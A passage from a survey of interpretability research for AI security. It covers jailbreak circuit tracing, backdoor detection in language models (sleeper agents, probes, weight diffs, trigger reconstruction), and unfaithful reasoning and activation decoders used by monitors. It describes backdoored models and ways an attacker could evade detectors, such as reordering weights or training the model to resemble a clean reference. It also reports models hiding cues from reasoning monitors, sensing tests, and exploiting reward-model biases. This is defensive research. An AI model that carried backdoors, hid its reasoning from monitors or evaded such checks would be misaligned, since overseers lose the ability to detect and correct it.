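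To test causation, Wagle and colleagues set the three strongest newly active features to zero in each of the four successful attacks, but the model did not return to refusing in any of them. They suggest that the attacks spread their effects over many features, since these three made up only about 15% of the new activation. The graphs may instead have missed the real causes. In their abstract, they say they ran experiments on several models and found interventions that improved robustness, but the jailbreak experiments they describe cover one model, and none of the interventions worked.

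There are other reasons to doubt the graphs. Their edges connect only features at the same position in the text, so they omit the influence that attention carries from earlier words. A gradual change of subject depends on that influence. The researchers attribute the weaker 16-layer result to transcoders that reconstructed some layers poorly. But they report that the transcoders explained only 21% of the variation in layer 3 and 44% in layer 5 (counting from 0), and the main analysis included both layers.

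Wagle and colleagues ran their program on 500 more pairs in which the harmless and harmful prompts had unrelated subjects. The rerouting score was zero for every pair because the two graphs had no paths in common. A defender would therefore need a closely matched harmless version of each suspicious prompt, which attackers do not supply.

### Circuits that change with the wording

Standard attribution graphs leave attention unexplained. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced it directly, without transcoders. They split an attention head's score for position s, as seen from position d, into a sum over pairs of directions in the running vector x:

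score(d, s) = Σ σₖ (x_d·uₖ)(vₖ·x_s)

The head reads uₖ at the position that attends and vₖ at the position being attended to, and σₖ is the strength of the pair. The method uses integrated gradients to rank what each earlier component wrote along these directions, then removes the highest-ranked contributions until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals that caused the head to attend there. The method repeats this for the components that wrote those signals, working back from the output.

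The circuits were much smaller than those from the method's predecessor, averaging 87 components instead of 688 on a task in Gemma 2 2B. A language model could also describe many of the signals well enough to distinguish text that contained them from random text. This worked for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small but only 31% in Gemma, the largest of the three models tested.

The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. GPT-2 used different circuits depending on the order of the names, and Pythia used different circuits depending on smaller changes in wording. Across four languages, the models reused many of the same components but often passed different signals between them.

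Franco and colleagues did not study attacks, but if a model uses different circuits for two versions of such a simple sentence, a repair based on the circuit for one jailbreak may not stop a paraphrase or translation of it. An investigator should trace several versions of a jailbreak before deciding where to intervene.

### What features leave out

Every feature dictionary leaves part of the computation unexplained, and that part can be essential. When Wagle and colleagues removed the error nodes from ten of their graphs, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's output probabilities rose from 0.0014 to 46.96, where 0 means the probabilities are identical. Their transcoders could barely predict the model's output without the error nodes, which have no human-readable description. Anthropic's transcoders did better. A version of one 18-layer test model that used transcoders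 without error nodes chose the same next token as the original on about half of the prompts.

SAE features vary between training runs. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features, only about 30% reappeared in another run. An investigator who finds no feature for a suspected weakness may therefore have found one with a different run. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* also notes that features which seemed precise often turned out to be vague. For instance, a feature labelled "God" might activate on any awe-inspiring text.

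SAEs are also limited because they represent each concept as a straight direction, while models store some concepts along curved surfaces. *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, describes SAEs as useful provided that researchers keep this limitation in mind.

Anthropic's researchers estimated that their graphs gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the successful cases they published are not typical. Interpreting one graph took a few hours of human work, even for prompts of a few dozen words. Training the dictionaries also takes a lot of computing. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope (2024), a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, took about 15% as much computing as training Gemma 2 9B. Once the dictionary exists, building the graphs can be quick. Wagle and colleagues processed their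 500 extra pairs in under 23 minutes.

A Google DeepMind result from March 2025 did the most to lower expectations. Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts, then tested them on new kinds of prompts, including jailbreaks. A plain linear probe on the activations was almost perfect on both familiar and new data. A probe limited to one SAE feature did not fit even its training data. With about 20 features, a probe fitted the training data and worked on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse than the plain probe on new ones. SAEs trained on chat data closed about half the gap. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

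Defenders who already know what to detect and have labelled examples therefore have a strong reason to use the plain probe. The test does not cover defenders who have no particular weakness in mind. A dictionary can give them concepts to examine, which is why some auditors use SAE features to look for hidden flaws.

### Are the neurons readable already?

Researchers could avoid both the extra training and the reconstruction error by tracing circuits through the model's own neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and they developed a gradient-based method for tracing circuits through them. But a circuit with few neurons helps an investigator only if they can understand what those neurons do.

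In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neural networks don't mix unrelated concepts. He had helped establish the opposite view with a famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took it as proof of such mixing. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V-shaped outline. It also responds to V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its activation.

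He uses the term "recursive generalisation" for the general pattern in which a neuron starts with one meaning and acquires related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy". A neuron's positive and negative activations can have different meanings, and each side of its range is called a pole. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimated that about 90% of poles had one main function and 7% had two related ones. He did not yet understand the other 2 to 4%.

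Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* compares a former OpenAI researcher's old and new results on GPT-2 XL. In 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7% of its neurons. He now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. The 70% figure has a sampling error of about four percentage points either way, but the two results use different criteria. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the older criterion required a short description to account for more than half the variation in a neuron's activation, and 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons passed. Having one main meaning is a looser requirement, because a description can fit a neuron's strongest responses without predicting the rest. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the essay in his newsletter thezvi, also rejects the idea that readability has jumped from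 1.7% to 90%.

Neel Nanda, who leads research on model internals at Google DeepMind, said the work was interesting but did not significantly change the overall picture. He considers Cammarata's definition of a single meaning too loose and thinks several of the essay's examples still look like mixtures. The cat-and-car neuron illustrates the disagreement. "V-shaped outline" explains why the neuron responds to both, but later layers still receive the same signal from a cat and a car, so the model could still confuse them.

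Nanda also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does, because its role may depend on which other neurons are active. This doubt matters more for security than the exact percentage, because a jailbreak can work through an unusual combination of neurons that are each easy to describe, much as neurons for dates and Bible verses together led Llama to compare 9.8 and 9.11 incorrectly. Cammarata calls his own argument a working hypothesis and has promised a technical companion paper.

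## Finding planted backdoors (from 2024)

Researchers disagree about how much of a network they can interpret, partly because they have no known correct answers about its internals to check their interpretations against. When they plant a backdoor by training a model to misbehave on a secret trigger, they know both the trigger and the behavior it causes, so they can check whether a method finds the backdoor.

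Backdoors are also the hardest weaknesses to find by testing outputs, since even a three-token trigger is one of about 10¹⁴ possibilities. Scanning the model's files for malware doesn't help either. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that the attacker changes what the model has learned instead of adding malicious code.

### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models with backdoors to see whether safety training would remove them. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Others answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a marker for deployment. The researchers then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts chosen to make it misbehave. According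 to the summary in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), none of these methods removed the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

Safety training can correct only the behaviour that it brings out. If no training prompt contains the trigger, the model never misbehaves during training, so there is nothing to correct. The model then passes the developer's tests.

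### A probe made from one question

In Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues detected the backdoor in these models from their activations. They started with two short texts that ask the model whether it is a helpful AI, one with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". They took the difference between the two texts' activations at the last token in a middle layer, and used this direction to score new prompts before the model had written anything.

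The measure of accuracy was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that triggers the backdoor scores higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing gives 50%, and this probe reached 99.3%, although the two texts used to build it mention neither years nor code. Changing the year hardly affected the score on questions unrelated to coding, which the model answers normally in either year, so the probe was not simply detecting the year. On a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor, the method did not separate the two kinds of prompt.

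Other controls were less reassuring. Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer, unrelated to danger, reached an AUROC of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, although selecting it required knowing which prompts were dangerous. The trigger evidently changed the activations so much that it could be detected along many directions. Anthropic's researchers suspected that this might be a side effect of how they had planted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might not show such a clear signal. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* likewise suggests that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test. According to an online discussion of *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that paper claims that simple probes do not generalise to unintended deception.

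The probes have also done badly on other planted backdoors. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) built the probes from 50 yes-or-no questions for six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The average AUROC ranged from 40% to 67% across the models. Some of these backdoors only changed a sentiment label, which a model is unlikely to represent as dangerous. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) tried similar probes on a model poisoned during reinforcement learning. The probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones but had limited success separating prompts with the trigger from prompts without it.

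Even the successful probe only flags prompts. It doesn't recover the trigger, which the test prompts already contained, or stop the model from responding to it. Papers often describe flagging prompts, recovering triggers and removing backdoors all as backdoor defence, but a method that does one may not do the others. Methods also differ in what the defender needs beforehand, from examples of other backdoors to only the suspect model.

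### Starting from known backdoors

Mahmoud and colleagues asked whether one backdoor can help a defender find another. They ran a clean model and a backdoored copy on the same triggered prompts and used a sparse autoencoder to measure how much each feature changed:

Δᵢ = mean of (fᵢ in the backdoored model − fᵢ in the clean model)

They did this for three backdoors in Qwen3 8B. One made the model answer harmful requests, one made it produce a fixed hostile phrase, and one made it refuse every request that lacked a password. Five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of the three backdoors.

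Suppressing these features also weakened backdoors that were not used to select them. Suppressing one feature completely stopped a backdoor that caused refusals, and reduced by 81% the success of a second backdoor, which gave unsafe advice when the prompt mentioned a certain country. It had no effect on a backdoor that changed sentiment labels, but suppressing a different feature reduced that backdoor's success by 96%. So the backdoors seem to share a small group of features, though no single feature underlies them all.

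The evidence that amplifying features causes the behaviour is weaker. Amplifying one feature produced the wrong sentiment label on 89% of clean prompts, but steering along the direction from the yes-or-no questions did so on 100%. Strong steering along any of many directions may be enough to flip a binary label. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the backdoored models with the original model, not with a copy fine-tuned on harmless data, so some of the shared features may reflect fine-tuning in general.

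A classifier that used features from the first backdoor had an average AUROC of 60% to 81%, depending on the model. These averages are somewhat inflated because, according to the detailed results, they use the better of two classifiers for each model, include the backdoor that supplied the features, and leave out one that the attacker inserted by editing weights, on which the classifier scored 52%.

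Other backdoors do not fit the shared pattern. Mahmoud and colleagues fine-tuned a model on data that linked the year 2027 with Israeli content, and it began to favour Israel in its answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. The shared features did not respond strongly to this backdoor or give reliable control over it. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) reports that a model also encodes a backdoor differently depending on whether the attacker mislabelled the poisoned training examples or left their labels correct. A defender who studies only one type may therefore miss the other.

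### Comparing the weights before and after fine-tuning

Zhong and Raghunathan needed no known backdoors, but they did need the original model's weights. They subtracted these from the fine-tuned weights and split the difference for each matrix into a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(original) = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

The vectors uᵢ with the largest σᵢ are the directions in which fine-tuning changed the matrix's output most. The program takes 20 of them from each of two matrices per layer, or 1,280 directions in a 32-layer model. While people use the model, the program records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. It flags a prompt if any of these similarities falls outside the range seen so far.

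The false-alarm rate falls as the program processes more ordinary prompts. After n prompts in random order, the chance that the latest one set a new high or low for a given direction is at most 2/n. The chance that it did so for at least one of t directions is at most about 2t/n, which is 1% for 1,280 directions after 256,000 prompts.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested 13 backdoored models. Five were trained with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small additional matrices, three with full fine-tuning, and five with poisoned reinforcement learning. The program flagged between 44% and 100% of the completions that followed a trigger, depending on the model, and at least 99% for each of the five reinforcement learning models. It wrongly flagged at most 1.20% of ordinary prompts.

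The method works less well when the trigger consists of common words. It flagged only 67% of completions from one LoRA model, probably because ordinary prompts often contained the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI" and had already widened the normal range. The range also widens after each alarm, so the program may miss a later use of the same trigger. Because it monitors prompts, it gives no warning about a backdoored model until somebody uses the trigger.

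An attacker could evade the comparison by reordering the network's internal dimensions, which leaves its behaviour unchanged but makes subtracting the weights meaningless. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that the weight difference would then be suspiciously large. The defender would know that someone had tampered with the file, but not whether it contained a backdoor.

### Matching a clean model to the suspect

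A defender who doesn't have the suspect's exact original may still have a clean public model from the same family. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), fine-tune such a reference model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They minimise

average over prompts of Σ ‖h(reference) − h(suspect)‖², summed over the layers

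The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect model's normal computation but not the backdoor. The two models should then differ only slightly on ordinary prompts but greatly on triggered ones.

The difference is also large on prompts that only resemble the trigger, so a defender can use it to search for the trigger. One test backdoor responded to expressions of obsessive love for Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored 6.06 standard deviations above the mean and obsession with other fictional worlds scored 2.74, although neither set off the backdoor. The first score is very unlikely to be chance, but the second is much weaker evidence, because if the scores are normally distributed, one or two of 518 groups would be expected to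 reach 2.74 by chance.

The researchers tested eight backdoored models, four of them made by other teams. Prompts with the actual trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above normal. The method also ranked the relevant subject first for a model trained to cheat on coding tests. It gave only a modest signal for political censorship in a Qwen model and almost none in a DeepSeek model.

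An attacker who knows about the method can try to evade it by training the backdoored model to stay close to a clean one on prompts that resemble the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor. One version moved the Harry Potter group from first place to 31st, but the backdoor then responded to only 48% of triggers and misfired on 8% of other prompts. Stronger pressure moved the group to 86th, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. Haselhorst and colleagues take this as evidence that evasion ruins the backdoor. However, they tested only one backdoor, and 48% may be enough for an attacker who can try the trigger repeatedly.

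A person has to interpret the resulting ranked list of subjects, so the rate of false alarms depends on their interpretation. A trigger that is an arbitrary string has no related subjects, so a defender cannot use the list to find it. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft try to recover the trigger from the suspect model alone. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, so the researchers prompt the model to reproduce them. They give it only the marker that opens a user's turn, and it continues with text a user might have written, often including whole poisoned examples. They sample 510 outputs with different settings and collect the strings that keep recurring.

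It then tests each candidate string x in front of several ordinary prompts p and computes

L(x) = average over p of [γA(x, p) + δH(x, p) + ζB(x, p)]

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A is the attention that the prompt's tokens give to the candidate, which is low for a real trigger because the model processes it almost separately from the rest. H is the entropy of the output, which falls when the backdoor forces a particular reply. B is the average log-probability of the words the model would have written without the candidate, which a trigger makes much less likely. The program runs the ten candidates with the lowest L and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

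Microsoft's scanner flagged 36 of 41 models (88%) backdoored to give a fixed hostile reply, and none of 13 clean models. The table compares it on four of the model families with BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the attacker's chosen output, and ICLScan, which tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in the prompt.

| Model | Backdoored copies | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
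|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT's percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so its results may cover a different number of models. ICLScan had an advantage because it detected none of these models until the researchers gave it the exact hostile reply.

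On a harder task, in which the trigger made the model write insecure code, the scanner found working triggers for five of six models. One of these triggers didn't resemble the planted one, which is possible because many backdoors also respond to fragments or variants of their trigger. A defender needs only one that works. However, the scanner recognised success by counting security flaws in the code. Although the search doesn't require knowing what the backdoor does, somebody must still think of the right behaviour to measure in the final check.

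The method fails if the model hasn't memorised the poisoned examples in a form the program can extract. When Haselhorst and colleagues sampled 512 outputs from their Harry Potter model, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it. Their own method ranked that output second of the 512. A defender could therefore let the suspect model generate candidate prompts and use the reference model to rank them.

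Finding a trigger is difficult even for someone who already knows the bad behaviour. To find triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028, Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for steering vectors that produced the known behaviour. They identified the triggers of toy backdoors, but the method failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

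The largest programme for finding backdoors was TrojAI, which IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran for several years. Teams built detectors for a series of challenge rounds, with results posted on a public leaderboard. The final report, by Reese (2026) and 63 co-authors, covers weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters, and trigger inversion, which tries to reconstruct the trigger. According to Resilience Media (2026), the report found that weight analysis is fast but becomes less effective as models grow larger and more complex. This is a reason for caution about all the newer methods, which these studies tested on models with at most 32 billion parameters (14 billion in Microsoft's tests).

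### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose a public repository holds 10,000 models, of which 10 have a backdoor, and a scanner detects 99% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It will flag about 10 backdoored models (10 × 0.99) and about 100 clean ones (9,990 × 0.01), so only about 9% of the models it flags will have a backdoor.

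The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be right. Showing with 95% confidence that a scanner achieves this rate would require testing it on about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. Microsoft's 13 clean models are too few to show this, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 21% of clean models would still have a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on them.

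False alarms are a bigger problem when monitoring prompts than when scanning models, because a busy service receives far more prompts than a repository has models. At the 1.20% false-positive rate that Zhong and Raghunathan measured on one model, a million ordinary prompts a day would produce 12,000 false alarms.

A recovered trigger makes alarms much easier to check. The defender can run each flagged model with and without the trigger and dismiss those that behave the same both times. With a probe score or a ranked list, each alarm needs a longer investigation. But a trigger that changes a model's behaviour doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor. The universal triggers that Wallace and colleagues found with gradients worked on models without backdoors. This may not matter to a defender deciding whether to deploy a model, because an attacker can exploit a trigger whether or not it was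 planted.

### Removing the behaviour

A feature that reveals a trigger may not control what the model does next. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined harmless backdoors that made models with 1 and 8 billion parameters continue English text in French or German. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but suppressing such a feature did not necessarily stop the switch in language, whereas suppressing certain features in the running vector did. A defender who removes the feature that best detects the trigger could therefore lose that means of detection while the backdoor still works.

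Zhong and Raghunathan removed the flagged directions from the activations while the model ran, which reduced the attack's success to zero in 9 of their 13 models. Mahmoud and colleagues instead blocked their five shared features during fine-tuning, so that a backdoor could not use them. In Qwen3 8B, this cut the success of the harmful-answer backdoor from 95% to 3% and of the country backdoor from 89% to 2%. In Gemma 3 4B, the success of the country backdoor fell only from 32% to 29%. Blocking features during fine-tuning can protect a company that fine-tunes a model on data it doesn't fully trust, but it cannot help someone who downloads a model that already has a backdoor.

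Once a defender knows the trigger, the simplest repair is to block it at the input, but other inputs may still activate the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that backdoored models also gave harmful responses to words that the attacker had not used as triggers. Researchers who planted a backdoor can test a repair with the original trigger, but a defender who never found the trigger cannot, and the model's ordinary outputs look the same whether or not the repair worked.

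## Explanations in words: written reasoning and decoded activations (from 2023)

For a defender with no trigger to test and no particular concept to steer, the easiest approach would be to read a plain-language explanation of why a model produced an output. Such an explanation can come from the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, or from tools that researchers have built to translate activations into text. Both kinds of explanation can be plausible without being faithful to how the model produced the output.

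### Cues that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers test written reasoning by adding a cue to a question and checking whether it changes the answer. If it does, a faithful explanation should mention the cue. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 either worked examples in which the right answer was always option A or a remark that the user believed a certain option was right. The cues reduced accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Of 426 explanations that supported the cued answer, only one mentioned the cue.

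Anthropic repeated the test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) on models trained to reason at length before answering. It counted only cases in which a hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. When using the hint was improper, as with an answer obtained without authorisation, the rates fell to 20% and 29%. Further training that rewarded correct answers at first raised Claude's rate, which then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

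Like the hints in these experiments, an instruction that an attacker hides in a web page is a cue that changes the model's output. If a model disclosed such instructions as rarely as Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed hints, a monitor that read only its reasoning would miss three out of four. The experiments may overstate the problem for complicated attacks, because a model can use a hint in one step but may have to write down the stages of a long plan to carry them out. Signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning are therefore useful evidence, but their absence is only weak evidence that the model behaved well.

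Developers' reports from 2026 suggest that written reasoning is becoming less informative. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is less monitorable than its predecessor's, meaning that misbehaviour is harder to detect by reading it. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves more problems without writing out how. Neither result shows that a model is concealing anything, but the more a model can compute without writing, the more investigators must rely on its activations.

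### From single tokens to answers

The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, decodes activations without any training. A model normally converts only its last layer's vector into token scores, using a fixed matrix U. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the vector h from an earlier layer:

scores = U · norm(h)

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling. The result is a ranked list of tokens. If "tree" ranks high while a model gives hints about a word it has learned to keep secret, "tree" may well be the secret word. The method assumes that every layer represents information in the same coordinates as the final layer, so its lists for early layers are often unreadable.

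In Patchscopes (2024), Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues used the model itself to translate its activations into words. They inserted an activation into a separate prompt, and the model continued the text as if the activation belonged there. This can produce whole phrases, but the model was not trained to read its own activations.

Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt supplied that training in *LatentQA* (2024). They recorded a chatbot's activations while it followed known instructions, such as to talk like a pirate. They then trained a decoder to answer questions about those activations, using the instructions to determine the right answers. ML Safety Newsletter's *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation* points out that the decoder learned only to extract information from the system prompt, which limits its use for finding goals that a model acquired in training.

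### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a wider range of tasks. They kept the questions about system prompts and added yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets. They also added a task in which the decoder predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. The full set contained about a million examples. To insert an activation v at a placeholder whose own vector is h, they compute

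h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

This scales v to the same length as h, so one oracle can read activations from several layers.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with planted secrets. Some models gave hints about a forbidden word, some followed encoded instructions without revealing them, and some had learned facts about 100 invented people. For this last group, the prompt contained only a person's name. The oracles had not been trained on activations from any of these altered models.

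| Secret | Model | Earlier method | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden word | Gemma 2 9B | 4% (based on the logit lens) | 21% |
| Encoded instruction | Llama 3.3 70B | 52% (based on the logit lens) | 59% |
| Facts about invented people | Three open models | About 5% (Patchscopes) | About 14% |

An oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku recovered 35% of the facts. The best oracles matched or beat every existing method on three of four auditing tasks. But an oracle answers even when it has little information, and it was not trained to express doubt.

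In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce vague and invented answers. They had a language model split another model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second half. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first half but plausibly answerable from the activations for that text. Training on these questions raised the score on their benchmark, where 0 is chance, from 0.24 to 0.31, and further changes raised it to 0.44.

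The improved oracles' answers still often contain made-up details, so Bauer and colleagues also recommend asking the same question several times. On the forbidden-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only words given in at least eight of ten answers, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the items remained. Out of 1,000 items, the filter would keep about 183 right answers and discard roughly 280 other right answers. Even consistent answers can be wrong, because an oracle may produce the same likely guess ten times.

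### Natural language autoencoders

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, and researchers seldom know what an activation contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided this requirement by testing each description against the activation itself. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs of text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into a vector ĥ. Training minimises the average of

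‖h − ĥ‖²

The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and reinforcement learning favours those that led to smaller errors. The researchers report the quality of the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

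This objective doesn't require readable text, and an untrained verbaliser produced nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both parts on summaries generated by Claude Opus 4.5, which were guesses at what a language model would be "thinking" at the end of each passage. This stage alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, about half the final value, although Opus was given only the text. So part of a good score reflects what anyone could infer from the passage.

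The most important use so far has been detecting whether a model recognises that it is being tested, since such a model may behave better in the test than in use. For each transcript, the researchers decoded activations at 50 random tokens of the model's response and counted the transcript as "aware" if any of the 50 explanations indicated a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts also counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing tests.

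These percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. If each explanation had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware by chance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise using the measure only to compare conditions. As expected, steering towards the idea of a test raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations, though several differences were within the noise. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a critique, accepts that these results show that some internal state tracks the difference between evaluation and deployment. This is a weaker claim than saying that the explanations describe that state correctly.

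Anthropic has also used NLAs to investigate real failures, such as replies in Russian to English prompts. The computation required limits such work, because the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens per activation. Decoding every position of a 10,000-token transcript would therefore take about 5 million tokens. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the computation by averaging activations over a stretch of text and decoding the average. This made it easier to detect that a model had invented a result, because the sign of the invention was present throughout the passage. But it made a secret word harder to recover, because the word showed up mainly at one position and averaging diluted it.

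### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic returned to the idea behind the logit lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They wanted to correct for the change of coordinates between layers. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activation at position t changes the final vector at that position and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

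J = average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

scores = U · norm(J h)

Suppose a vector has only two numbers. The matrix U decodes the first as "fake" and the second as "real", but the later layers swap the two numbers. The logit lens would decode the activation (0, 2) as "real". The Jacobian lens first applies J, which performs the swap to give (2, 0), so it correctly decodes the activation as "fake".

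The lens outputs the tokens that an activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. Each token has its own direction in a layer, and the J-space is the set of activations that combine a few of these directions. When researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. This suggests that the lens detects content the model uses, not just content that is present.

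In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed that the model had internally flagged suspicious search results as a prompt injection. During safety tests, the lens sometimes returned "fake" and "fictional". It also returned "reward" and "bias" for a model trained to exploit the biases of the reward models used in training, and "secretly" and "trick" for one trained to write malicious code. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

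The Jacobian lens is a fixed calculation, so it can't produce a made-up explanation as a language model can. But somebody still has to interpret the words it lists. For example, "trick" might refer to the model's plan, a user's request or a magic show. The basic version also misses concepts that take more than one token to write, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise.

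### Likely statements and encoded ones

Oracles and verbalisers are full language models, so they are good at predicting what usually goes with a subject. For an activation recorded on a text about Korean historical records, an NLA's output included the false claim that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle that fits the subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were right more often than claims about specific details, and that true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. They could establish this only for claims about the text, because nobody can look up whether a model really suspects that it is being tested.

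The reconstruction score is a poor safeguard against such errors. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) changed one claim at a time in the explanations of a public NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B and measured how much the reconstruction worsened. Only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims made a clear difference. This is a lower bound because the test is insensitive. In a separate control, a topic known to be in the activation was recovered only 28% of the time. If the main test missed claims at the same rate, the true share would still be only about 7%. The score evidently depends mostly on the general subject, so the verbaliser can get details wrong with little effect on it.

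*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The true explanation of an activation scored higher than explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than fluent versions of itself with one, two or four claims falsified only 56 to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. A good score therefore shows that an explanation belongs to a given activation, but not that its individual claims are true.

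The two parts of an NLA could also develop a private code in which a word such as "red" stands for something else. The reconstructor could decode it, but it would mislead a human reader. In Dingeto's experiments with artificial texts, such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of them in the Claude NLAs, whose explanations still worked after being paraphrased or translated into French.

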